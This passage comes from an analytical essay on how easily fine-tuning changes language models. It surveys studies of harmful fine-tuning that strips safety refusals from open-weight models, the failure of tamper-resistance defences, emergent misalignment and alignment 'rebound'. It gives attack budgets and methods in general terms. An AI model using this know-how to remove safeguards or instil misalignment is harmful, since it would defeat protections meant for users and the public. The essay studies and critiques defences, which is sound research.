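Model m is more plastic than model n across I if, in addition, D(m, i) > D(n, i) for at least one of those runs. This is a partial ordering, so it can leave some pairs unranked. Across the three budgets, J and K are both more plastic than L, but neither J nor K is at least as plastic as the other. No two of the earlier models A, B and C are ranked, because the order of each pair reverses somewhere among their three runs.

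Averages show why the ordering matters. Give the three budgets any weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, none of them negative and at least one above zero. Then

J's score − L's score = 5w₁ + 30w₂ + 5w₃

J's score − K's score = 20 × (w₂ − w₁)

The first difference is positive whatever the weights, so a firm that cares about small runs and a security team that cares about large ones must agree that J is more plastic than L. The second difference is positive only if the run with 1,000 examples has more weight than the run with 100, so the two can disagree about whether J or K is more plastic. With equal weights, J and K both score 55.

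Conversely, if J scores at least as high as L under every set of weights, it changes at least as much in every single run, since one could put all the weight on that run. The ordering therefore contains exactly those comparisons that no choice of weights can reverse. Other summaries cannot reverse them either, although they can produce ties. For example, J and L both need 1,000 examples to change 30% of their answers if the developer can choose only from the three listed budgets.

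Adding runs to the class can leave two models unranked, but it cannot reverse their order, because once J has changed more than L in one run, no later result can make L at least as plastic as J across the whole class. If the models are ranked by a single summary figure, added runs can reverse their order, as in the earlier example of model A.

However, the ordering covers only the listed budgets. Even if extra training never reduces the change in either model, J might have changed 12% of its answers at 300 examples and L 28%. Under the same assumption, K and L cannot change places between 100 and 1,000 examples, because K has already reached 30% at 100 and L doesn't reach it until 1,000. They could change places between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

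As the number of runs grows, chance is more likely to reverse at least one comparison between two models. Suppose L is less plastic than J in all of 20 runs, but random variation reverses each measured result 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false reversal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Experimenters would need to repeat the runs and ignore reversals too small to distinguish from chance.

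### Data built to move one model

The researcher still chose the runs, and a different choice can produce a different ordering. Suppose K's developer wants to advertise K as steady and leaves out the run with 100 examples. J then ranks as more plastic than K across the remaining two runs, because it changes more than K at 1,000 examples and by the same amount at 100,000.

Adding contrived runs can disrupt the comparison between K and L even more. An engineer with L's weights could search for 200 strange texts that change L as much as possible while hardly affecting K. The search could succeed because each example's effect depends on the weights, which differ between the two models. If training on these texts changes 80% of L's answers and 2% of K's, K is no longer more plastic than L across the enlarged class.

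If she could choose any training program, she wouldn't need to search. She could use one that checks whether the weights it receives are L's, replaces them with a flatterer's if they are, and otherwise leaves them alone. Someone could write such a program for any model. So no two different models with room to change could be ranked across all possible runs, because one program would change only the first and another only the second.

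This program's result depends on the starting weights, so the earlier rule against overwriting does not exclude it. But the result depends only on whether those weights match a preset value.

A defender of the response curve can reply that every claim about plasticity should name the class of training runs it covers. K is still more plastic than L across the three original runs, whatever the engineer does. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer the original runs to the engineer's. If only a purpose can supply that reason, then anyone using a response curve still has to make a choice that depends on purpose, about which runs to include instead of how to summarize them.

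### Predicting untested runs

Nobody can measure a full curve. Five budgets, five learning rates, five LoRA ranks and 20 data sets make 2,500 combinations, or 7,500 runs for each model if each combination is run three times. Any published curve is therefore a small sample of the possible runs. Readers can look up the results for the runs in the sample, so the word "plastic" is useful only if it helps them predict the results of runs that nobody has carried out.

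This standard can also be used to choose the class without appealing to a purpose. A family of runs is natural to the extent that results on some of its members predict results on the rest. A chemist can estimate the melting point of one piece of copper from that of another, but she can't learn much about the objects in a handbag by weighing one of them. By this standard, the engineer's 200 texts don't belong in the same family as ordinary data. L's results on ordinary data don't predict that the texts will change 80% of its answers, and that figure doesn't predict how L will respond to ordinary data. A security team worried about such texts would therefore have to search for them directly.

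The simplest successful prediction would use one number for each model and one for each run:

D(m, i) ≈ p(m) × s(i)

Here p(m) is the model's plasticity and s(i) is the strength of the run. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is Lewontin's additive case on another scale. J and L fit the rule at the two smaller budgets, where J changes twice as many answers as L. K doesn't fit, because it changes six times as many answers as L at 100 examples, and the rule then predicts that K will change an impossible 180% of its answers at 1,000 examples. Even J and L depart from the rule at 100,000 examples, where both have changed nearly all their answers, so a better version of the rule would level off near 100%.

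If some rule of this kind worked, the response curve would no longer replace the single trait. It would show that the models had one, at least across that family of runs. Researchers could test this as follows:

1. Choose 30 models from several developers and 60 runs that vary in budget, learning rate and data, then carry out every run on every model.
2. Use all the results from 20 of the models to estimate the strength of each run.
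3. For each of the other ten models, use the results of 15 runs to estimate its plasticity, and predict its results on the remaining 45.
4. Compare the errors with those of a simpler prediction, that each new model will change as much as the average model did in the same run.

If the plasticity score predicts no better than the average, it is useless for prediction. If it predicts much better, and extra numbers for each model add little, the models differ in a single trait across that family. If separate scores for small and large budgets greatly improve predictions, "plastic" covers at least two traits, much as "strong" covers both potency and efficacy in drugs.

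The 45 runs must include kinds of data that are absent from the 15. Otherwise a good result might show only that 1,000 examples of office correspondence have much the same effect as 1,100. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar precaution in testing a system that proposes improvements to language models. Its researchers trained the system without any records from the Qwen3 family, then tested its proposals on that family. The average gain was 0.054 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, against 0.022 for the best alternative. Lessons from other model families therefore carried over to Qwen3, though they were about how to improve models, not how easily models change.

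To predict a run with new data, the researchers would also have to describe the data by measurable features, such as the share of flattering answers. A column headed "customer 12" records what happened with one customer's data but gives no basis for predicting what will happen with customer 13's. Taylor (2006) makes a related criticism in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, arguing that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors.

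Some evidence suggests that a measurement taken before training can be informative. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined 379 gene-function terms that a model had matched to the wrong identifiers and that did not appear in its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning still led the model to the right identifier for 5.8% of them, or about 22. Before training, the researchers had checked whether the model ever produced the right identifier when they made its answers more random. A statistical model that used this check and the identifier's popularity put pairs of terms in the right order of learning about 90% of the time. But the researchers fitted it to the same terms, so the 90% doesn't measure how well it would predict new results. The study also compares different facts rather than different models.

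Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's experiment is closer to the proposed test. The web copy lost more refusal than the safety copy under both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so the order in either run would have predicted the order in the other. But with only two models and two runs, a random guess would have been right half the time.

Even after a successful test, researchers might still have to choose how broad a family of training runs to include. Nearly identical runs will always predict one another well, so researchers would have to weigh accuracy against breadth. They could start with a narrow family and widen it step by step. If the average error stays near 3 points as they add new subjects, budgets and learning rates, then jumps to 20 when they add reinforcement learning, the jump marks a boundary that nobody chose. If the error instead rises steadily from 3 points to 20,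 someone has to set the boundary by deciding how much error is too much, which depends on what the predictions are for.

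## Whether the order of models survives a change of budget and settings

If real models kept the same order in every training run, as J and L did at their three budgets, an investigator could say which model is more plastic without specifying an intervention class. They would need to specify one only to say how much each model changes, so the choice of class would matter much less.

J and K show that the order can change, but whether it does in practice has to be tested. A larger budget or a new data set may reverse the order, so that the model that had changed less now changes more. It may also level the models, so that both change by about the same amount. Levelling is the milder result because it doesn't contradict a ranking made at a smaller budget, but only limits how far that ranking applies.

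Most of the evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests. Developers who publish a model's weights can't control what others do with them, so researchers have designed defences that alter a model before release to help its refusals survive later fine-tuning. Many comparisons are therefore between a model and its defended version, not between models from different developers.

### Twenty-one models at their worst

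Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Six of these fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless material, and one disturbs its internal calculations while it answers. For each model and modification, the researchers tried 40 settings, for 7,560 trials in all. They kept the setting that produced the most harmful answers, as long as the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test (a model that began at 45% had to stay at 40.5% or above). Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far the answers comply with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they are.

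For each of the 21 models, at least one modification pushed harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all ended between 0.86 and 0.90, so close together that they can hardly be ranked.

The search method accounts for some of this levelling, because it looks for the run that damages each model most instead of applying the same run to every model. Suppose one model scores 0.9 after one kind of training and 0.5 after another, and a second model does the opposite. Their scores differ by 0.4 in both runs, but each model's worst score is 0.5. Models with similar worst cases can therefore still differ widely under any particular run.

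The gaps between models also depend partly on how much lost ability an investigator will accept. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost ability, one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

Models can also rank differently by final score than by change in score. Before any modification, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base version, without post-training, scored 0.31. The post-trained model ended at 0.90, a rise of 0.26. The base model ended between 0.86 and 0.90, a rise of at least 0.55. An assessor who cares how dangerous the finished model is will rank the post-trained version as equally or slightly more dangerous, but the base version is about twice as plastic when measured by D, the size of the change.

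The effect of post-training varied by family. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended less harmful than their base versions at four sizes. Post-trained Llama 3 models typically ended more harmful than their base versions, clearly so at 1 billion weights but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. Results from Qwen3 alone might therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that post-training makes models in general harder to change.

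This contrast is weaker evidence about plasticity than it looks, because the harmfulness score combines willingness to help with ability to help. Two models can score differently even if training weakened their refusals equally. A breakdown of the Llama scores shows similar refusal rates in the base and post-trained versions, and the post-trained models scored higher because they wrote better answers. In Qwen3, the difference came from both more refusals and poorer answers.

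### Worst cases and averages

Hossain and colleagues also averaged each model's scores across the malicious modifications. Each score is already the worst of 40 settings, but the average still separates some models better than the single worst score does. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, a gap of 0.08, while their worst scores were 0.85 and 0.89, a gap of 0.04.

The worst score is still the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, but the average better reflects how much searching the attacker would have to do, since a model that resists most kinds of modification leaves fewer that work.

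Accidental damage should be averaged separately from deliberate damage. CRL is a defence that changes how a model represents harmful material internally. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious modification, both versions averaged 0.85. A hospital that fine-tunes on its own records would therefore have a reason to prefer the defended version, even though a security team testing for malicious modification would find almost no difference between the two.

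In another experiment, the researchers weakened one form of fine-tuning by allowing at most 64 steps and making only 2% of the examples harmful, then tuned the settings of two defences. Against this weaker fine-tuning, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength version, every defended model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

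The two models with Booster were therefore 0.34 apart after the weak intervention and at most 0.18 apart after the strong one. The difference after the weak intervention is large enough to matter to a firm whose data might contain a few harmful examples. But a developer who advertised the defended Qwen3-8B as hard to change would have to add that this holds only for small amounts of mostly harmless training.

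### When the attacker chooses the budget

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, varied the length of training more systematically. They applied six defences to four models, then fine-tuned every defended model with three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, which gave 72 defended runs. For comparison, they trained the four undefended models in the same way. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run, which gave response curves showing how both changed with the length of training.

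Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. Final scores converged most clearly for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

The levelling was not universal. On the Zephyr model, the defence VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout training at every learning rate, though it lowered the model's starting general score from 0.664 to 0.425. VAA did worse on Qwen3-8B. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and the general score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A ranking of defences on Zephyr would therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on Qwen3-8B.

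The rise and fall on Qwen3 shows that more training can undo an earlier change, so an experimenter cannot estimate results between two measured budgets by assuming that the change never shrinks. The fall probably occurs because a badly damaged model gives answers that are of little use for any purpose, harmful or not.

Zloczower and colleagues explain the general pattern by the fact that the developer acts before the attacker. The developer has to finish the defence before publishing the weights, whereas an attacker can examine the weights before deciding how long to train. If the developer prepares for 1,000 steps, the attacker can use 3,000, and the developer can no longer extend the defence.

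The way the defences are built makes this worse. The researchers reviewed 15 of them and found that each is designed for a limited kind of attack. Some train the model to keep refusing under limited disturbances to its weights or internal activity. Others simulate a short period of harmful fine-tuning and penalise its success, or try to make harmful training ruin general ability too. Later training can exceed the limits the designers had in mind, and one would expect protection to weaken when it does.

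This argument gives a security team a reason to include large budgets in its intervention class. But a customer who will train for 50 steps only needs the model to keep refusing for that long, and a defence that fails at 3,000 steps may still achieve this.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about small budgets. Each run began with the learning rate rising from zero, so the early measurements come from the slow start of a long run. A run planned to be short would be set up differently and might change the model more in the same number of steps. The researchers also did each run only once. The six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished within 0.012 of each other, so a second set of runs could easily produce a different order.

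### Repetitions, software and small changes of setting

Repeating an experiment has been enough to overturn some reported results. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the demanding tests its designers used. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, on the weights each defence's designers had released.

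A re-evaluation of RepNoise kept the original program, data and settings but shuffled the training examples, which the original experiment had presented in a fixed order. It repeated each run five times with different shuffles. At two of the learning rates, the highest harmfulness score among the five runs was almost as high as the score for the model with no defence. The originally reported figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were correct measurements of one outcome out of many.

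Changing the training software, the settings of the run or the wording around the test questions also altered the results considerably. Few people would mention such details when they call a model resistant. Two programs that both train for "1,000 steps at this learning rate" can produce models that behave differently, so this description doesn't fully specify the class of training, though a developer may assume it does.

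Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody could ever open it. They recommend that people who make claims about a model's safeguards limit those claims in the same way, which applies the incompleteness thesis in practice.

Chance affects a model's refusals after fine-tuning even when nobody is trying to remove them. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two ordinary sets of instructions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of examples and other chance features of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through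 the data. These runs and a further experiment on the Llama model produced 150 checkpoints. The researchers counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced Llama models that fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in sampling the finished models' responses, not from training. But a researcher who ran the recipe only once could not have known which end of the range they had reached.

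In the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found, the highest and lowest of five runs differed by 9 points. This gives a rough estimate of how large a difference between models must be to stand out from chance. Five draws from a bell-shaped distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. If an experimenter trains two models once each, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and only gaps above roughly 11 points stand out. With five runs of each model, the threshold falls to roughly 5 points. Most comparisons should need smaller gaps than these, since the estimate uses the worst case. Still, many published differences between models are smaller than 11 points and rest on single runs.

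### Reversals between data sets

*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that allow a more direct test of whether the order reverses. LoX is a defence that needs no further training. It compares a model's weights before and after safety training, finds the main directions in which they moved, and moves them further in those directions.

To test it, the researchers gave two types of model different amounts of safety training. Before fine-tuning, none of the four resulting models complied with any of the test's harmful requests, so their compliance rates after fine-tuning equal D in percentage points. The table gives the rates for the models without LoX.

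| Model and number of safety examples | After mathematics problems | After general instructions | After a small attack set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 22,500 | 47 | 69 | 69.3 |
| Llama-2, 65,600 | 11 | 32 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, 22,500 | 12 | 80 | 48.3 |
| Mistral, 65,600 | 22 | 69 | 36.6 |

The two Llama-2 models differ only in the amount of safety training. The one with more safety training lost much less of its refusal after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and general instructions, but more after fine-tuning on the attack set, so neither model is more plastic across all three data sets.

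The partial ordering from the previous section ranks only one of the six possible pairs, the first and last models in the table, because the Llama-2 model with less safety training changed at least as much as the Mistral model with more in every column. Some of the reversals are small enough to be accidents, such as the one-point difference between 11 and 12, but the largest are not. The Llama-2 model with more safety training changed 37 points less than the corresponding Mistral model after general instructions and nearly 48 points more after the attack set. The researchers used one pass of training for Mistral and three for Llama-2, so comparisons between the two types are less secure than the comparison between the two Llama-2 models.

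LoX helped in most tests. On the Llama-2 model with more safety training, it reduced compliance after training on one harmless data set from 52% to 7%, and after training on a malicious one from 63% to 9%. On the model with less safety training, it reduced compliance after training on mathematics problems from 47% to 13%, but raised it after training on the attack set from 69.3% to 81.3%.

When Perin and colleagues strengthened the training, LoX kept its advantage at every setting but one. They trained for six passes on each of two harmless data sets, using two learning rates for each. The exception was training on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 0.0001. There the defended model did no better than the undefended one after the first and sixth passes and did worse after the second, although a test with about 100 questions can't establish a small reversal. At half that rate it kept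 its advantage throughout, so doubling the learning rate was enough to erase the defended model's advantage.

### LoRA rank and broader traits

Refusal is a narrow trait, and few researchers have varied the training settings while measuring anything closer to character. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws that the text never mentions, then asked it general questions unrelated to code.

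After training with LoRA at low ranks, 3.4% of the answers were both coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same examples. The researchers also measured whether training had moved the model along the internal direction that separates misaligned answers from ordinary ones. On a scale where 1 means exactly that direction and −1 the opposite, the value was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

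This result shows that a model that resists full fine-tuning may not resist LoRA, even though full fine-tuning can make every weight change that LoRA can, and many more. Training follows one path through the possible weight changes, and adding more adjustable weights can change where that path leads. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a general shift in persona is a convenient way to fit the flawed code when only simple changes are possible, and that a model with more freedom can learn the flaws without that shift.

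The pattern also depended on the data. After full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice, more than 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. Under full fine-tuning, the same model would therefore look almost immune to emergent misalignment to a researcher who used only the flawed code, and very susceptible to one who used the medical advice. The study covers one family of models, some results rest on a single repetition, and the main comparison used twice the learning rate for full fine-tuning as for LoRA. It shows that the effect of training on one model can change sharply with rank and data, but it doesn't show that the order of two models can reverse.

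In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) directly compared five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine or law, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in that subject and in others. Across the runs, they varied the LoRA rank, learning rate, number of examples, number of passes and other settings.

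The rates themselves differed widely. What stayed nearly constant was the relation between the rate in the trained subject and the rate elsewhere:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe answers about another subject 31% of the time. If more training raised the medical rate to 84%, the other rate would rise to 50%.

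For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models fairly well. On the line for sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal, so a model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them roughly as often about money. For unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-14B, changing the LoRA rank or using full fine-tuning altered the slope β by at most 0.13.

The researchers also tested the lines on models they had not used to fit them, and a plasticity score would need a similar test. A line fitted to four models accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth model's flattery in other subjects, but only 67% for unsafe answers. OLMo-3-7B was an exception for one pair of subjects, with a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

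One change of method did alter the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers of the model, unsafe behaviour spread further from early layers than from late ones. With medical training and tests on home repairs, the slopes were 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The results of runs that train all the layers thus seem to predict one another, but not the results of runs that train only some layers. This is the kind of evidence needed in the search for a natural class, because nobody decided in advance where the boundary would be.

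However, this regularity can't be used to rank the models by plasticity, because nearly all of them share it. It describes how far a trait spreads once a model has acquired it, but the models differed substantially in how much training they needed to acquire the trait.

### Comparisons that keep their order

Some orders survive a change of budget. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models with about a billion weights, trained on general text, then on text about music, then on instructions. It compared five ways of preparing a model to keep its musical knowledge during the last stage. The order of the five methods had emerged 6% of the way through that stage and was the same at the end.

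In the same experiments, the models' performance before the final stage did not predict how much they benefited from seeing musical text early. This agrees with Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's matched pair, which had similar scores beforehand but responded differently to later training. However, these experiments measured retained knowledge rather than character, and the stable order was among methods of preparation within a single sequence of data sets.

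*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that appears to concern image generators, reports a similar result for learning rates. Safety declined smoothly as the rate increased from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and the safety training methods kept their order. The result is useful mainly as a sign that more than one laboratory has found stable orders.

### The amount and the kind of training

The experiments suggest that changing the amount of training disrupts the order of models less than changing its kind. When experimenters kept the data fixed and trained longer or at a higher learning rate, the gaps between models mostly shrank or the order persisted. The clear reversals came when they changed the data, as with the two Llama-2 models. A result from Fraser and colleagues also hints that the data matters. The Llama model lost far less of its safety when they replaced the human answers in their harmless data with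 answers the model had written itself, keeping the questions and the training method the same. This is only a reasonable guess, because too few studies vary both the amount and the kind of training. If it is right, someone who calls one model more plastic than another should take most care in describing the data.

In the experiments on refusal, models became nearly equal after a few thousand steps, and many of them kept most of their general ability. For this trait, then, a class of training procedures can be too large to distinguish models long before it includes the kind of training that the argument from unlimited training relied on, which was so extensive that it might erase the starting model. An investigator who wants to compare models has to use smaller budgets, where the differences are real but depend more on the details of the run.

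Refusal may be unusual in this respect. A model can comply with at most all of the harmful requests, so scores have a ceiling, and they bunch together near it. Developers also usually teach refusal late, with much less data than pre-training uses, so it may be easier to remove than traits a model acquires throughout training. Hossain and colleagues did not test defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as filtering its pre-training data.

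Hossain and colleagues also tested mostly small models, with up to 8 billion weights, and made only preliminary tests of larger ones. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Under another kind, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.89. Greater size did not protect these models, but two large models are too few to show whether the order of large models is more stable than that of small ones.

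## Whether resistance depends on the direction of the change

Each model may be plastic towards some behaviours and rigid towards others, much as an English speaker usually learns Dutch faster than Japanese, while a Korean speaker usually learns Japanese faster than Dutch. Which model is more plastic would then depend on the behaviour being trained. That would help to explain why changing the data reversed the order of models more readily than changing the amount of training.

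A direction of change runs from a starting behaviour to a target, so moving from candour to flattery is a different direction from the reverse. The two may take different amounts of training. For example, a developer might need 200 examples to make a model flatter its users and 5,000 to make it candid again. If resistance does depend on direction, an experimenter can't treat the training data as an incidental setting to hold fixed, because the data determine which change the experiment measures.

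### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, which makes change in that direction easier than in others. An aligned model is one trained to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing harmful requests. They call the tendency to return "elasticity" and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to revert under opposing training, and to revert faster the more thoroughly developers have aligned it.

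Their theory treats training as compression, since better predictions allow a shorter code. The compression rate is the length of the code divided by the length of the original. For each dataset Dᵢ, Ji and colleagues define a normalised rate

γᵢ = log M − (compression rate of Dᵢ)

where M is the number of different texts that their idealised model distinguishes.

The theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is very large and stands for pre-training, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Then, as D₃ grows,

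dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides stay in proportion, up to constant factors. With a billion pre-training examples and 100,000 alignment examples, k is 10,000, so the fit to the alignment data should change roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues interpret both changes as losses, meaning that a little further training worsens the fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size.

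They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both, so the stiffer spring stretches less. If one has a stiffness of 5 newtons per centimetre and the other 500, a force of 10 newtons stretches the first by 2 centimetres and the second by 0.02. Stiffness stands for a dataset's size, and stretch stands for the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. Unlike a stretched spring, which returns by itself when the force stops, a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again.

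The proof assumes that an idealised model learns the exact frequencies of texts up to a certain length and nothing about longer ones. It also assumes that these frequencies are unrelated across datasets and all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues regard the Pareto assumption as the theory's main limitation. The assumption that the model trains on all three datasets together matters more for fine-tuning, because developers train in stages and the latest stage often has an effect out of proportion to its size.

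The theorem also has a sign problem. A lower compression rate means a better fit, so γ as defined should rise when the fit improves, yet Ji and colleagues describe a lower γ as better and interpret a rise as a loss. The proof also drops a term as large as one that it keeps. For example, suppose each text is either half or one and a half times as common as the average, independently in each dataset, and D₁ is ten times the size of D₂. With the dropped term included, adding a D₃ one-tenth the size of D₂ lengthens the code for an average text from D₁ by about 0.0003 bits but shortens the code for one from D₂ by about 0.003 bits.

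The second change is roughly ten times the first, much as the theorem predicts, but the model's fit to the smaller dataset, D₂, improves. It improves because unrelated new data make the mixture more even and so reduce the influence of D₁, which is a poor match for D₂. The changes have the same signs under Pareto frequencies when D₁ is much larger than D₂. The idealised model therefore explains why the fit to a small dataset is easy to disturb, but not why further training should undo alignment, so the case for elasticity has to rest on experiments.

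### Resistance and rebound in experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues gave three Llama models one pass of supervised fine-tuning and saved each model after every third of the data. They collected answers from the saved versions, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three datasets. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.096, on losses of roughly 0.15 to 0.32.

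The results are impressively consistent, but the two directions used different target texts. If earlier versions wrote shorter or more repetitive answers, those answers would be easier for any model to predict. Training an unrelated model on each set of answers would show how much of the gap comes from the texts.

To test for rebound, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and hostile film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe replies in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first but fell faster when the negative training began. The fall then slowed and levelled off, leaving them with lower scores than models with less positive training.

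Ji and colleagues explain the fast fall as rebound and the levelling off as resistance, since by then the model is close to its pre-trained behaviour. Returning to the same behaviour might make the scores of differently trained models converge, but it doesn't explain why they would cross. Perhaps longer positive training also teaches a model to separate positive from negative more sharply, so that a few negative examples are enough to switch it.

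Rebound grew with size among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and a version with 72 billion weights showed it too. It also grew with the amount of pre-training in versions of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Larger models also rebounded more when the researchers reversed the order and trained them first on negative reviews and then on positive ones, so the pull isn't specifically towards hostility. But larger models usually learn more from each example, whatever it contains, so these comparisons can't distinguish a pull towards pre-training from faster learning in general.

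Of Perin and colleagues' two Llama-2 models, the one with more safety training lost more of its refusals than the other after fine-tuning on the attack set, where rebound predicts it, but not after fine-tuning on harmless data. The extra safety training therefore seems to have made the model more plastic towards harmful answers when fine-tuned on the attack set and less plastic towards them when fine-tuned on harmless data, though this is a single pair of models.

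### Where harmless training leads

In the rebound experiments, the later data directly opposed the earlier data. Harmless data are a better test of the theorem, which assumes that the later data are unrelated to all earlier data. If pre-training itself makes a model tend to revert, its old behaviour should come back even when nobody trains for it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a test of this kind on models that were pre-trained on different mixtures of text and then post-trained. After further training on multiple-choice questions and Python programs, the models generally stayed as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training, whatever their pre-training mixture. The paper found no sign of the predicted elasticity in this setup.

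In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did find that fine-tuned models shifted towards their pre-trained versions, but the size of the shift depended on which harmless examples they used. They ranked 15,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs by gradient size, a measure of how strongly each example pushes the weights. They then trained copies of two models on the 3,000 pairs with the largest gradients, 3,000 from the middle of the ranking, or 3,000 chosen at random. The table gives the KL divergence of the resulting models from the original pre-trained and aligned versions, and how often attacks got them to comply with harmful requests.

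| Model and examples | Divergence from pre-trained version | Divergence from aligned version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The random examples gave results in between on every measure. Strong examples moved the models further from their aligned versions and left them closer to the pre-trained ones. Many of these examples asked for very short answers, where an aligned assistant would normally write at length. Part of the shift may therefore be a return to shorter answers, although the models also became easier to attack.

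Bach and colleagues also checked whether strong examples push the weights along the line from the aligned version back to the pre-trained one. In parts of the final layer, strong examples did so slightly more than middling ones, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.41, but there was no effect in the middle layers. The researchers call this preliminary. Together with the result from *Alignment Pretraining*, it suggests that some harmless data undo alignment and others don't, so "harmless fine-tuning" is too broad to treat as one type of intervention.

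A model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the original Gemma-2-2B with copies that had gone through one round of fine-tuning and then a second in reverse, chosen because their behaviour had returned to its starting level. These copies still gave the data from the first round a higher probability than the original did. The researchers accept that this is compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pre-training can't explain it alone, because the first round had left a lasting trace.

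### Abilities under a thin layer

An earlier study shows how much difference such a trace can make. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had learned. They trained some models to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*.

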